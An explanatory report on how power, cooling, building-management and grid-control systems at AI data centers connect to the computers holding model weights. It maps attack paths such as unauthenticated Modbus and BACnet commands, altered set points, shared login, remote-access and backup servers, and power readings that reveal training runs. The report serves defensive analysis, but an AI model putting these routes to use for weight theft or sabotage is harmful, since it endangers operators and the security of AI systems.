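# Building, power and grid control systems as network paths into AI data centers

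## What are the facility systems of an AI campus?

An AI campus is a site with one or more data centers that train and run large AI models. Its computers need uninterrupted electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which must be removed. Small computers control the breakers, batteries, generators, pumps and chillers that supply the power and remove the heat. Engineers call these small computers operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology that stores and processes data. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A data center's facility systems are all of its OT, including cooling, power, backup supply, fire protection and building control. A facility network connects these systems to one another.

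The same buildings hold the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which encode what it can do. RAND (2024), a US research organization, noted in a study of how to protect weights that anyone who copies them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, at a tiny fraction of what training cost. Facility systems have links that run off the site to the companies that maintain the equipment and, increasingly, to the operators of the power grid. This raises the questions of whether an intruder could reach the weights through a pump controller or a grid link, and what an intruder could do without reaching them.

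The machinery has grown with the computers. Data Center Frontier's *Powering Up for AI* reports that for decades a rack (one cabinet of servers) drew less than 30 kilowatts. It lists a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors at more than 250 kilowatts and projects that later racks will exceed a megawatt. At 250 kilowatts each, 4,000 racks draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

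### From the substation to the rack

Power reaches the campus at a substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's voltage to a medium voltage, usually between 10,000 and 35,000 volts. The most important controllers there are protective relays. A relay continuously measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when either goes outside the limits in its settings, as in a short circuit. Anyone who can change those settings, or send the "open" command directly, can cut power to a large part of the site. A remote terminal unit next to the relays sends their readings to a control room and passes commands from the control room back to them.

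Switchgear, rows of cabinets full of breakers, then splits the supply into feeders for individual buildings. It has its own relays and meters, and an operator can open or close its breakers from a screen.

The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) uses batteries and power electronics to carry the load when the grid supply is disturbed. FMJ's *Evolving Power Management* describes it as a bridge to generator power. Its controller measures the voltage and frequency of the incoming supply and the charge of the batteries. It can switch the load to the batteries, back to the grid, or to a bypass that leaves the computers unprotected. Generator controllers start the engines, synchronize the generators with the rest of the supply, and close the breaker that connects them.

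Two recent designs put this equipment under fewer controllers. ABB's *Next Generation Medium Voltage Architecture for AI Data Centers*, which promotes the company's own products, proposes moving the UPS to medium voltage. Its reasons are that low-voltage units waste power in conversion, limit how far a site can scale and make it harder to meet grid rules on riding through faults. With this change, each UPS controller would probably serve a larger block of computers. Emerson's *Coordinated Microgrid Control for a North American Hyperscale Data Center Campus* describes a site that generates its own power and uses a single control system for generation, storage, supporting plant and electrical infrastructure, which is convenient for operators but would also help an intruder.

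Inside the data hall, power distribution units divide the supply among the racks. They measure the current on each circuit, and some can also switch individual outlets on and off. A power monitoring system (meters and software) records electrical conditions from the substation to the racks.

### From the chip to the open air

A rack that draws 250 kilowatts also gives off 250 kilowatts of heat, far more than fans can comfortably blow out of one cabinet. Liquid does it instead. The flow a rack needs is its heat output divided by the liquid's heat capacity and by the temperature rise the designer allows:

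flow = 250 kW ÷ (4.2 kJ per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 6 kg per second

At full power, one such rack needs about six liters of cooling water per second if the water warms by 10 °C.

The liquid passes through metal plates on the chips and on to a coolant distribution unit. A heat exchanger in the unit transfers the heat to a second water loop, which serves the building, without mixing the two liquids. The unit's controller measures temperature, pressure and flow, detects leaks, and adjusts pump speeds and valve positions. The building loop runs to chillers, which cool the water by refrigeration, or to cooling towers, which cool it by evaporation. A chiller's controller reads water temperatures and refrigerant pressures and starts, stops or throttles the compressors. A tower's controller sets fan speed and water supply. Air handlers in the hall remove the heat that the liquid does not absorb.

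Many of these devices are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that run one control program over and over. The program compares a measurement with a target, called the set point, and corrects the difference by moving a valve or changing a motor's speed. In the most common scheme, the size of the correction depends on how large the difference is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. An intruder can do harm without understanding the program, because changing the set point is enough to make the controller bring the water to the wrong temperature.

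The building management system (BMS) sits above the individual controllers and consists of the central software and controllers that monitor and adjust cooling and other building equipment. Systems of this kind often also handle fire alarms and door locks. According to NIST, when someone holds a badge to a reader, a door controller checks the credential against an access server, which may be on the premises or in a vendor's cloud.

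### From the sensor to the business network

Engineers usually sort all this equipment with the Purdue model, which ranks the parts of an industrial site by their distance from the physical process. Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment for this purpose, applies the model to data centers roughly as follows.

| Level | Role | Power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Physical equipment | Transformers, breakers | Chillers, towers, pumps, coolant distribution units |
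| 1 | Basic control | Relays, remote terminal units, meters | PLCs, motor drives, pump controls |
| 2 | Supervision of one area | Power monitoring system, substation screens | Plant and loop management software |
| 3 | Operations for the whole site | Shared | Shared |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone between OT and business computers | Shared | Shared |
| 4–5 | Business network | Shared | Shared |

Readings travel up the levels, for example from a flow sensor to a pump controller, then to the loop software, and then to the site's operations room. Commands travel in the opposite direction. SCADA is supervisory software that collects readings from many controllers across a site or grid and sends commands to those controllers. It works at the second and third levels.

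The levels show defenders where to put firewalls. NIST advises allowing connections only between adjacent levels, so that a computer on the business network at Level 4 can never connect directly to anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. It adds that sites differ considerably in how they treat traffic leaving the control network, and suggests making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. Much of the concern about control systems is over incoming commands, but someone trying to steal model weights cares at least as much about getting data out.

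The systems in the table are less separate at real sites. Siemens sells a software suite that combines building management, power monitoring, SCADA and data center infrastructure management (software that tracks servers, racks and their power use) in one view. Stouffer and Galler (2026), in *Building Automation and Control System Cybersecurity*, warn that the risk of attack rises significantly as owners integrate building control networks with corporate networks and the cloud. The age of control equipment adds to the risk. NIST puts the life of ordinary IT equipment at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15 or more, so a campus built this year will probably replace its processors several times before it replaces its chiller controllers. To install a security patch on OT, owners must often plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead.

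### The languages the controllers use

Controllers exchange readings and commands in set formats called protocols. The three that matter most here are BACnet, Modbus and DNP3. BACnet is the main protocol for building equipment, with an estimated 60% of the market according to *On Building Automation System Security*, a 2025 survey by Morales-Gonzalez, Harper and colleagues. Modbus is simpler and older, and is common in meters, drives and industrial controllers. A Modbus message is essentially a request to read a numbered slot in a device's memory or write a new value to it. DNP3 comes from the electricity industry, where utilities use it between control centers and substations, so it is a likely choice for a link between a campus and its grid.

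The common forms of all three accept commands without proof of who sent them. According to NIST, "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level." LMU's OT security notes (2026) explain that a traditional BACnet device accepts commands from any source, so anything on the network can read its values, change them or order a restart.

The reason is largely historical. Modbus dates from 1979 and BACnet from 1995, and both could run over dedicated wiring inside a plant or building, where anyone able to send a message already had physical access. Later versions put the same messages on ordinary Ethernet and internet-style networks, where a sender can be anywhere the network reaches. Some older wiring is still in use. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues examined a real two-building installation in which Ethernet cables carried BACnet within and between the buildings. One controller connected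 that backbone to a string of devices on older two-wire cabling, and another connected it to a third network with a different protocol. Firewalls and virtual network divisions, rather than the protocols themselves, limited who could get in.

Secure versions have been available for over two decades, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as quoted by MeriTalk. Their most useful feature for control traffic is signing, which attaches cryptographic proof of who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Encryption, which hides the content, matters less for data such as pump speeds. Yet CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) reports that sites often leave the secure features switched off to simplify integration or keep older devices working.

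Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarizes CISA's interviews with operators about the obstacles to adopting secure protocols. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Some protective messages in electrical systems must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that older devices could sign them in time. They also feared that an expired certificate (the digital credential behind a signature) would make a device drop a safety message. These operators ran water, transport, chemical, energy and food systems, not data centers, but campus operators buy much of the same kind of equipment and dislike outages at least as much. A cheaper fix is to keep the old protocol and add a gateway that authenticates traffic between network segments, though messages behind the gateway remain as unprotected as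 before.

### Where the weights are, and three kinds of harm

An intruder with full access to such a network can stop a pump, but that does not give them access to a model's weights, which are elsewhere. A weight-bearing network is any network from which a computer can read a model's weights. It includes the storage that holds the files, the servers that load them into memory to train or run the model, and any administrator's machine with permission to open them. This definition covers more than the isolated storage network that RAND recommends at its highest level of protection, because RAND makes an exception there for models in production use, whose weights are in the memory of many servers at once.

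A computer on the facility network can read temperatures, pressures, currents and breaker positions, a few bytes at a time, while a computer on the network that holds the model weights can read files that RAND in 2024 already measured in terabytes. The two networks can share a building, a cable duct or even a switch and still be separate, as long as no traffic can cross between them. They stop being separate once a single computer can communicate with both and pass data or commands between them, and some management computers are connected to both.

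Three harms are worth separating because each requires different things of an attacker. The first is theft of the weights. The attacker needs a path to the weights, or to a system that can read them, and a way to get a very large file out. Breaking into a chiller can be only one step in the theft. On RAND's five-level security scale, the goal of Level 5 is a system that could plausibly thwart most top-priority attempts at weight theft by the most capable states. At Level 3, RAND already wants developers to monitor and secure their full supply chain, including air conditioners. Door controllers are also facility systems, and they matter here because RAND lists getting past physical access controls among the ways to steal weights.

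The second harm is disruption or damage, which an attacker can cause without any path to the weights by controlling the relays, the UPS or the coolant pumps. NIST's list of threats to OT includes unauthorized changes to controller programs and alarm limits, which can shut a process down early or push equipment past its tolerances. Cisco warns that an attack or even a mistaken setting could take down an entire data center. RAND's scale covers only theft of weights, so an intruder could still shut off the cooling at a campus that meets every Level 5 requirement.

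Third, information about training can leak. An attacker only has to read measurements, not send commands, and a copy of the data held by a contractor or a utility may serve just as well. Electricity use follows the computing closely, rising when a large training run starts and falling when the run pauses or crashes. At a site with 250-kilowatt racks, a sudden rise of 100 megawatts means that at least 400 racks have started work together. From a few months of such readings, a competitor or a foreign government might estimate when a developer began a run, how long it lasted and how much hardware it used. NIST lists theft of operational information as a threat, but only in general terms and without mentioning AI. The link between power readings and computing is therefore much more certain than how much anyone could learn from them about a particular model.

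## Where do facility systems connect to the AI computers?

Many data center operators aim for an air gap, meaning no network connection, between their facility systems and their computers. But genuine air gaps are rare outside military and similar high-security sites, according to *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026), an analysis by Uptime Institute, a company that researches and certifies data centers. Operators move data across the gap on USB drives, through APIs (interfaces that let programs exchange data), and through web portals on virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections for remote users.

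Most of this exchange is occasional: an operator might copy power totals or maintenance records once a week or once a quarter. Live exchange is less common because it needs network ports that stay open and more trust in the systems at both ends. Uptime Institute expects most operators to stay opposed to live exchange for now, but argues that many can no longer justify keeping the systems separate, because they need live figures to fit dense AI hardware into the available power and cooling. Its account shows that exchange between the systems is normal, but doesn't give the number of operators using each method.

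NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI processors, designs its recent liquid-cooled racks around a live data exchange with the building management system (BMS). The cluster manager in Mission Control, NVIDIA's software for running clusters of these racks, handles this exchange. NVIDIA's *BCM MQTT Point Interface Specification* (2025) lists 29 signals for the link. The BMS sends 25 of them, including temperatures, flows, currents and leak alarms. The cluster manager sends three, all about leaks, and both systems send the last, a heartbeat that confirms the link is working. Each signal is a single number with a timestamp.

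The signals travel over MQTT, a simple protocol in which programs post messages to a central server, called a broker, and other programs subscribe to the messages they need. In the 2025 design, the broker was part of the BMS, and the cluster manager connected to it. NVIDIA has since moved the broker to the computer side, where it runs with NVIDIA's software as part of DSX Exchange, a message hub for power, cooling, grid and job-scheduling systems. Synadia (2026), whose messaging software NVIDIA used, dates the announcement of DSX Exchange to May 31, 2026. The BMS now opens the connection, so a firewall could refuse every connection that starts outside the facility network. Requests from the computers can still reach the BMS over the connection it opened.

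The Mission Control manual (NVIDIA, 2025) places the MQTT program on the head nodes, the servers from which administrators run the cluster. The same management software can switch servers off and replace their firmware, the built-in code that starts a machine. A head node therefore communicates with both the BMS and the AI servers. It probably belongs to the weight-bearing network too, since anyone who controls it can likely read what the servers hold. An intruder in the BMS would still need a software flaw or a stolen credential to get from sending messages about water temperature to controlling a head node.

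### Coolant distribution units and leak detectors

A coolant distribution unit's temperatures, pressures, flow and running state go to the cluster manager with a list of the racks it serves. A warning that the flow has stopped has to arrive within seconds. If 50 kilograms of water stood still in a 250-kilowatt rack, it would heat up quickly:

250 kW ÷ (4.2 kJ per kg per °C × 50 kg) ≈ 1.2 °C per second

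The rack's graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the computing, slow down automatically when they get too hot, so they do not need a network message to protect them. But an early message gives software a chance to save or move the work.

Leaks are harder because the sensors report to different systems. NVIDIA puts some sensors inside each tray (one server or switch in the rack), at the metal plates on the chips and at the internal pipes. These report to the tray's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can read sensors and switch a server off even when its main processors are down. Sensing ropes and spot sensors on the rack's pipes, the coolant distribution units and the building's pipes report to the BMS. Neither the BMCs nor the BMS can detect every leak alone, which is the best argument for connecting them.

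### A leak under a rack, from the sensor to the job

Suppose that a pipe joint drips onto a sensing rope under a rack of 72 GPUs in the middle of a training run.

1. Water changes the rope's electrical resistance. A leak-detection module registers the change and signals a BMS controller, typically through a hardwired contact or a protocol such as Modbus.
2. The BMS controller opens the breakers that feed the rack and closes the valves on its supply and return pipes. This stops the danger without any help from the computer side.
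3. The BMS posts three changed values to the broker: leak detected, power isolated and liquid isolated. The broker passes them to the cluster manager.
4. By now the training job has probably failed, because its processors work in lockstep and 72 of them have lost power. The management software marks the rack as unhealthy. In Infra Controller, its newer product for managing servers, NVIDIA turns the BMS alarm into a health report that blocks new work on the rack.
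5. The job scheduler, which assigns work to servers, restarts the job on other racks from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. Mission Control tests each server before a job starts. If a server fails, NVIDIA has the scheduler take it out of service and put the job back in the queue.

The chain involves ten systems: the leak-detection rope, the detection module, the building management system (BMS), the breakers, the valves, the broker, the cluster manager, the scheduler, the servers and the storage that holds the checkpoint. It starts when the rope gets wet and ends with a saved copy of the model's weights. However, each link before the scheduler passes on only a few numbers, and no facility system communicates with the storage.

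When a tray leaks, the signal travels in the opposite direction. The BMC starts a shutdown timer and alerts the cluster manager over Redfish, a web-style protocol for managing hardware. Under the default rules in NVIDIA's manual, one or two leaking trays lose power and the rest of the rack keeps running. If three trays leak in one rack, the cluster manager turns off the whole rack and sends the BMS a request to cut the rack's power and liquid. Wider shutdowns start at five leaking devices in a row of racks, seven in a room and eleven in a building.

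These rules limit water damage, but false alarms could also stop a lot of computing. A sample log in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* lists four "large" alarms from December 2025 and January 2026, each of which cleared within two minutes. Real leaks rarely dry up that fast, so these alarms were more likely tests or faulty readings.

NVIDIA's documents differ on how much authority the cluster manager has over the valves. In the 2025 manual, the cluster manager sends instructions to the BMS. NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide*, written for DSX Exchange, describes the same messages as requests and leaves the decision to the BMS. But the guide also says the BMS should carry out a request to isolate a leaking rack, so the difference in wording probably matters more for cooling settings than for leaks.

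The network link is convenient for responding to leaks but should not be the safety mechanism. DSX Exchange does not guarantee delivery, and NVIDIA's *Integrator Quickstart* advises using a direct API when the sender must know that a particular request arrived. If an alarm were lost, the BMS might not repeat it for 100 seconds. NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* therefore leaves critical safety actions to the BMS and gives Infra Controller less urgent ones, such as shutting down the trays below a leak. If the leak is inside a tray, a signal must reach the valve, but a hardwired contact could carry it.

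### Power shelves and power distribution units

A power shelf converts the rack's alternating current to the direct current that the servers use. The reference rack in the NVIDIA manual has six shelves, each with six 5.5-kilowatt supplies, for a total of 198 kilowatts. The cluster manager reads the shelves' voltages, currents and temperatures, and immediately shuts off their output when it detects a leak in the rack.

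NVIDIA puts power shelves on a network for server management. The cluster manager logs in to them over Redfish, and the manual's example uses an administrator account. This network matters for the security of the model weights because Redfish also gives access to the servers' BMCs. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists functions for switching power, limiting power and changing the BMC's own settings. It also describes an optional internal link between a BMC and the server it manages. Infra Controller blocks the server from reaching the BMC over that link, but an intruder who took over a power shelf could still be on the same network as many servers' BMCs, unless the operator had divided the network further.

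Managing thousands of power shelves with software requires a network, but that network does not have to connect to the facility network. Power distribution units and the breakers that feed them are usually part of the facility side. The BMS sends their readings to the cluster manager, ideally every one or two seconds, along with each rack's power budget and current limits. If software enforces the budget, a false one could slow the servers down or let them overload a circuit. The link between the BMS and the cluster manager is mostly a convenience, since the power shelves already measure how much power the rack draws.

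### Software that caps or smooths power

During training, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, then wait for data at the same time. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, cuts its power by 80% almost instantly during these waits. If 50,000 H100s drawing 700 watts each pause together, the load falls by 28 megawatts within milliseconds. Power plants may need one to 90 minutes to adjust to a large change in load, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

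The GB300 rack smooths its power draw in three ways. At the start of a job, a controller gradually raises the GPUs' power limits. During the job, capacitors in the power shelves charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. The capacitors store 65 joules per GPU, enough to cover a 1,000-watt gap for 65 milliseconds. When the job stops, the GPUs deliberately keep using power and reduce it gradually. In a test during language model training, the new power shelves cut peak grid demand by 30%. Capacitors like these cannot cover swings that last minutes, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) points out, so a campus also needs large batteries.

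Software can fill the gaps too. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that keeps GPUs busy with throwaway calculations while they wait, drawing up to 800 watts. Users turn it on with one setting when they start a job. The engineers rejected a version that responded to events in the training program because it would have required large changes to PyTorch, the framework used for training.

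Other designs need no software. The rack power supply in *EasyRider* stretches millisecond changes in power over 30 seconds or more, using only its own electronics. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype, built from $3,500 of parts, that kept the change in grid power within a preset range while feeding a real training load. Smoothing is the fastest interaction between the computers and the power supply, and it can work without any network. But operators set the limits of NVIDIA's version over Redfish or with a program on the server, so an intruder able to change those settings could bring back some of the power swings.

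Power allocation is slower and depends more on software. Most data centers reserve enough power for each rack's peak demand. NVIDIA's Dynamic Power Software compares the power reserved for GPUs and racks with what they use, and lends the difference to others. In NVIDIA's tests, this cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts at the same output, which leaves room for 39% more racks. The program applies its power limits mainly over Redfish, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*. It can also act on BMS readings and on a grid operator's orders to cut power, but it works without DSX Exchange. The facility link adds information, for example that cool weather has freed some of the power set aside for chillers.

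### Software that combines facility and server data

Data center infrastructure management software collects much of the same data for people to look at. The controls design from Schneider Electric (2025), which makes power and cooling equipment, connects the BMS and the power monitoring system to Mission Control and to a company's business applications. In Mission Control 2.3, NVIDIA added a test version of a dashboard for rack power, cooling and leaks, alongside the existing dashboards for GPUs and jobs. Live displays need data every few seconds, but daily data is enough for planning where the next racks will fit.

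Almost all of this data can flow one way, from the facility to the computers. According to NVIDIA's guide for BMS contractors, about 99% of signals serve passive users, such as dashboards and building simulations. Uptime Institute describes an operator that is exploring hardware for one-way data flow so that it can find spare power and cooling across its sites and move GPU work there. Some products also control equipment. Vertiv offers software that can close valves, shut down coolant distribution units and switch off racks in sequence, and that shows several campuses on one screen. An intruder who took over that software could send commands as well as read data, possibly at more than one site.

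A combined database also makes it easier to learn about training from power data, because anyone who can read it can see which job caused each rise in load.

### Cooling run by AI

GPUs heat up faster than an ordinary cooling controller can respond, so operators often run the water colder than necessary and waste power. An AI system can instead use the racks' power readings to predict the heat and adjust the cooling in advance.

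Uptime Institute reports that a March 2026 pilot by the cooling-software company Phaidra, the cloud company CoreWeave, NVIDIA and the data center builder Applied Digital reduced temperature spikes in clusters of GB200 racks by 75 to 80%. The system responded in under 10 seconds, compared with three to five minutes for the coolant distribution unit's own controller. Uptime Institute thinks this speed probably requires a continuous two-way link between the racks' power ports and the controller. The AI changes the set point, so it probably also needs access to the control protocols. The pilot also sent data one way to a cloud service, but if the AI that chooses the set points ran there, commands would have to come back in.

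NVIDIA's newer design puts the BMS between the AI and the pumps. The AI posts a requested water temperature, and NVIDIA strongly recommends that the BMS check the request against fixed limits and a maximum rate of change. If the AI stops responding, the BMS should return to its normal settings. These checks would block an intruder's request for dangerously hot water, but only if the contractor programs them, and an intruder inside the BMS could change the limits. Cooling can run without the network link, which is needed only for AI control. The pilot fell back on ordinary control when the AI was down, and NVIDIA describes AI control as an optional improvement even for its newest racks.

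### Logins, remote access and backups

The remaining connections have little to do with pumps or power. They arise because it is cheaper to run one service than two.

A shared login service is the clearest example of a connection between facility systems and the AI computers. In NVIDIA's *Architecture*, DSX Exchange relies on Keycloak, an open-source login service, to verify software that connects to it. Infra Controller, which manages the servers, also works with Keycloak. If a campus used one Keycloak for both, an intruder who controlled it could create valid credentials for both systems. BMS equipment can log in with its own digital certificates instead, which reduces the dependence on Keycloak. Login checks have to finish within seconds, which a separate service for the facility network could also do.

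A remote-access host is a computer that staff or contractors log in to before they reach anything else. If a cooling contractor and a server administrator use the same host, it can connect to both networks, even if firewalls block traffic between them. A technician at a distant office needs a network connection but doesn't need to share a host with server administrators, although sharing one is convenient.

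Backups carry far more data than the other links. A backup server must read everything it copies, so one that stores both BMS settings and model checkpoints can read the model weights. It also moves very large files every day, so a few extra terabytes would be less noticeable in its traffic than among pump readings. None of the leak, power or cooling designs requires a shared backup system, and a small separate server could hold the facility's copies.

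### The internal flows

In the table, a network counts as necessary only where local controls or a hardwired signal could not do the job.

| Connection | Signal and direction | Protocol | Needed within | Is a network necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant distribution unit | Temperature, pressure, flow: BMS to cluster manager | MQTT | Seconds | No, GPUs protect themselves |
| Leak under a rack | Leak and isolation status: BMS to cluster manager | MQTT | Seconds | No, the BMS can act alone |
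| Leak inside a tray | Request to cut power and liquid: cluster manager to BMS | Redfish, then MQTT | Seconds | No, a hardwired contact could carry it |
| Power shelves | Readings and switching: both ways with cluster manager | Redfish | Seconds | Yes, but not the facility network |
| Power distribution units | Power, current, budgets: BMS to cluster manager | MQTT | 1–2 seconds | No |
| Power smoothing | Electrical response inside the rack | None; Redfish for settings | Milliseconds | No |
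| Power allocation | Power limits: power software to servers | Redfish | Seconds | Yes, but the facility link is optional |
| Infrastructure management software | Facility and server readings to one database; sometimes commands back | MQTT, APIs | Seconds to days | Yes for live views, but one-way flow is usually enough |
| AI-run cooling | Rack power to AI; set points to cooling | MQTT or control protocols | About 10 seconds | Yes for AI control, no for cooling |
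| Shared login service | Credential checks: both sides to one service | Web login protocols | Seconds | Yes, but sharing is only convenient |
| Remote-access host | Screens and commands: staff to both sides | VPN | Under a second | Yes for remote work, but sharing is only convenient |
| Shared backups | Large files: both sides to one server | File transfer | Hours | Yes, but sharing is only convenient |

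## What data and control links do grid operators require?

Groups of data centers sometimes drop more than 1,000 megawatts of load within seconds, a major reason grid operators now want live data from them. A grid stores very little energy, so generators must match demand from moment to moment. When demand falls suddenly, generators speed up and push the grid's frequency above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators have long planned for the failure of a big power plant but not for the loss of this much demand at once, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards.

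Grid operators also face power shortages when demand is too high on a hot or very cold day. They then want data centers to use less power, and they want a way to disconnect them as a last resort. Live data helps with both shortages and sudden losses of load. Control links help mainly with shortages, because a sudden loss of load is over before anyone could send a command.

### The July 2024 event in Virginia

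At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers. Arrestors divert voltage surges to the ground, and the failed one left a permanent short circuit. Relays opened the breakers at both ends of the line within a fraction of a second. Most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so the breakers were set to close again automatically, up to three times at each end, to test the line. Each test reconnected the short circuit and lowered the voltage throughout the surrounding area.

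| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | Arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | Both ends of the line reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | One end recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | The other end recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | One end makes its last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | The other end makes its last attempt |

During the dips, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40% of normal, and about 1,500 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid, all of it at data centers. The settings of the data centers' backup power caused the disconnections. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of them.

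An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) with batteries normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so demand on the grid drops only very briefly. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries. It starts the engine at once, and someone usually has to reconnect the load to the grid by hand.

Most of the lasting loss had another cause, which NERC learned about from the data centers' owners. Some sites have a control scheme that counts voltage dips. If it counts too many within a set time, typically three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power until staff manually switch it back. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) summarizes this as three strikes and you're out. On July 10, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, when the voltage had been low for only 166 milliseconds in total. About 1,260 megawatts of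 demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours.

The scheme makes sense for a single data center, since three dips in a minute suggest more disturbances are coming. It becomes a problem when many neighboring sites use similar settings and experience the same dips. If the breakers had waited more than a minute between reclosing attempts, the count might never have reached three. NERC now advises utilities to consider such loads when choosing reclosing times.

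The grid coped well this time. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

### Larger losses since then

The same thing happened in the region on a larger scale on July 22, 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) put the loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest PJM had experienced. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., and Dominion is the local utility.

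According to Dominion's preliminary findings, a badly tightened connection overheated and a wire pulled loose from its fitting. The breakers made repeated attempts to restore the line, as in 2024. About 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected within half a minute. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused roughly 1,100 more megawatts to disconnect. Dominion's load fell by 22%, from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts. Frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, about twice as far above normal as in 2024. PJM was back within its limits in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. Customers returned to the grid within half an hour.

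One data center also fed current into the broken line three times. Dominion doesn't explain why, but this is a good reason to let a utility see whether a campus's generators and breakers are connected to the utility's lines.

Texas has had smaller events. PJM (2026), summarizing NERC's lessons, reports that the Texas grid operator has recorded 26 losses of load after ordinary line faults. These involved cryptocurrency mines, which typically have no UPS and disconnect within milliseconds of a voltage dip.

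The remedy for these losses is to change a site's equipment or settings so that the site can ride through a dip, meaning that it stays connected or returns quickly. A live link to a control room would not have prevented any of them. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that Texas approved a ride-through rule on July 9, 2026, effective August 1. NERC left minimum ride-through requirements out of its first set of standards for data centers and expects to add them in 2027. Operators can still use a link to learn how much load has moved to backup power and when it will return, which matters because a sudden return of 3,800 megawatts could be as disruptive as its loss.

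### Measurements, instructions and breaker commands

A connection to the grid operator can mean a measurement sent out of the campus, an instruction sent in, or direct control of a breaker, and these create very different risks.

A utility can take the most important measurement without connecting to the campus. Its own substation has instruments on the lines that feed the site, and a remote terminal unit there can report total power, voltage and breaker positions every few seconds. The utility needs data from the campus only for what it cannot measure from outside, such as whether the load is running on batteries, whether the generators have started, and how much the site could reduce its draw from the grid.

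Even a campus's total power use can show when training runs start and stop. The utility has these readings no matter how well the campus protects its networks, and it may share them with the grid operator and other companies.

A grid operator's instruction to reduce load usually specifies a level and a deadline. It can arrive as a phone call, an email or a number sent to a controller. The campus decides how to comply, for example by pausing jobs or starting generators. If software acts on the instruction automatically, no person has a chance to spot a forgery first, so the message itself has to be hard to forge.

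A utility can open a breaker to cut grid power to the campus without the campus's consent, leaving it to run on its UPS and generators if they can take over. The utility normally has its own breaker at the connection, so this method can also work without any link to the facility network. The danger is a false "open" command on the utility's side, which at a one-gigawatt campus would remove two-thirds as much load as the grid lost in July 2024.

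### NERC's alert of May 2026

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). "Computational load" is NERC's term for data centers, AI training sites and cryptocurrency mines as users of power. Of NERC's three alert levels, Level 1 gives information, Level 2 recommends specific actions, and Level 3 lists actions that NERC considers essential to the grid (Lauby, *NERC Large Load Actions*, 2026).

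The alert went to utilities, planners and grid operators, not to data centers, so a campus will usually see these actions as conditions in its agreement with the utility. Three of the seven actions directly concern data and control links.

**Action 4** covers commissioning, the tests before and after a site first takes power. Among other checks, the utility and the customer should test their SCADA points, the individual readings and commands that the supervisory software handles, such as "total megawatts" or "open breaker 4." Engineers typically test a point by changing the value at one end and checking that the right value appears at the other. This catches dangerous mistakes, such as a command wired to the wrong breaker. After the site has power, both sides should confirm that their SCADA systems hold consistent data. NERC does not specify which points a site must have or which protocol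 should carry them.

Action 6 calls for the owners of transmission lines to install fault recorders. Ordinary SCADA is too slow to record what went wrong in Virginia. A system that took a reading every four seconds would have about a 1% chance of catching a 42-millisecond dip. A fault recorder keeps a continuous record at low resolution and saves a detailed one when something unusual happens. With 20 channels, 10,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, ten seconds of detailed recording would take up 4 megabytes, so the link to a recorder has to carry files as well as single readings.

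The utility can install its own recorder or get access to one that the data center already has. Installing its own is better for security because the recorder can go in the utility's substation, while access to the data center's recorder may require a link into the campus. NERC wants utilities to share the recordings with planners and other reliability bodies that need them to analyze a disturbance. The recordings would be much more detailed than ordinary power readings, so each additional copy would add to the security risk.

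Under **Action 7**, grid operators should set up "Interpersonal Communication" (NERC's term for any medium that lets people exchange information) with computational loads, and should issue instructions through "voice, SCADA, or other communication platforms" to prevent emergencies. A telephone would satisfy this wording, but NERC does expect the sites to obey the instructions. NERC also refers back to its Level 2 alert of September 2025. *Responses Due This Week on NERC Alert Related to Large Load Interconnection* (2026), from MRO, the reliability body for part of the central United States and Canada, quotes that alert as saying utilities should establish "operating protocols and the necessary communication infrastructure" for large loads.

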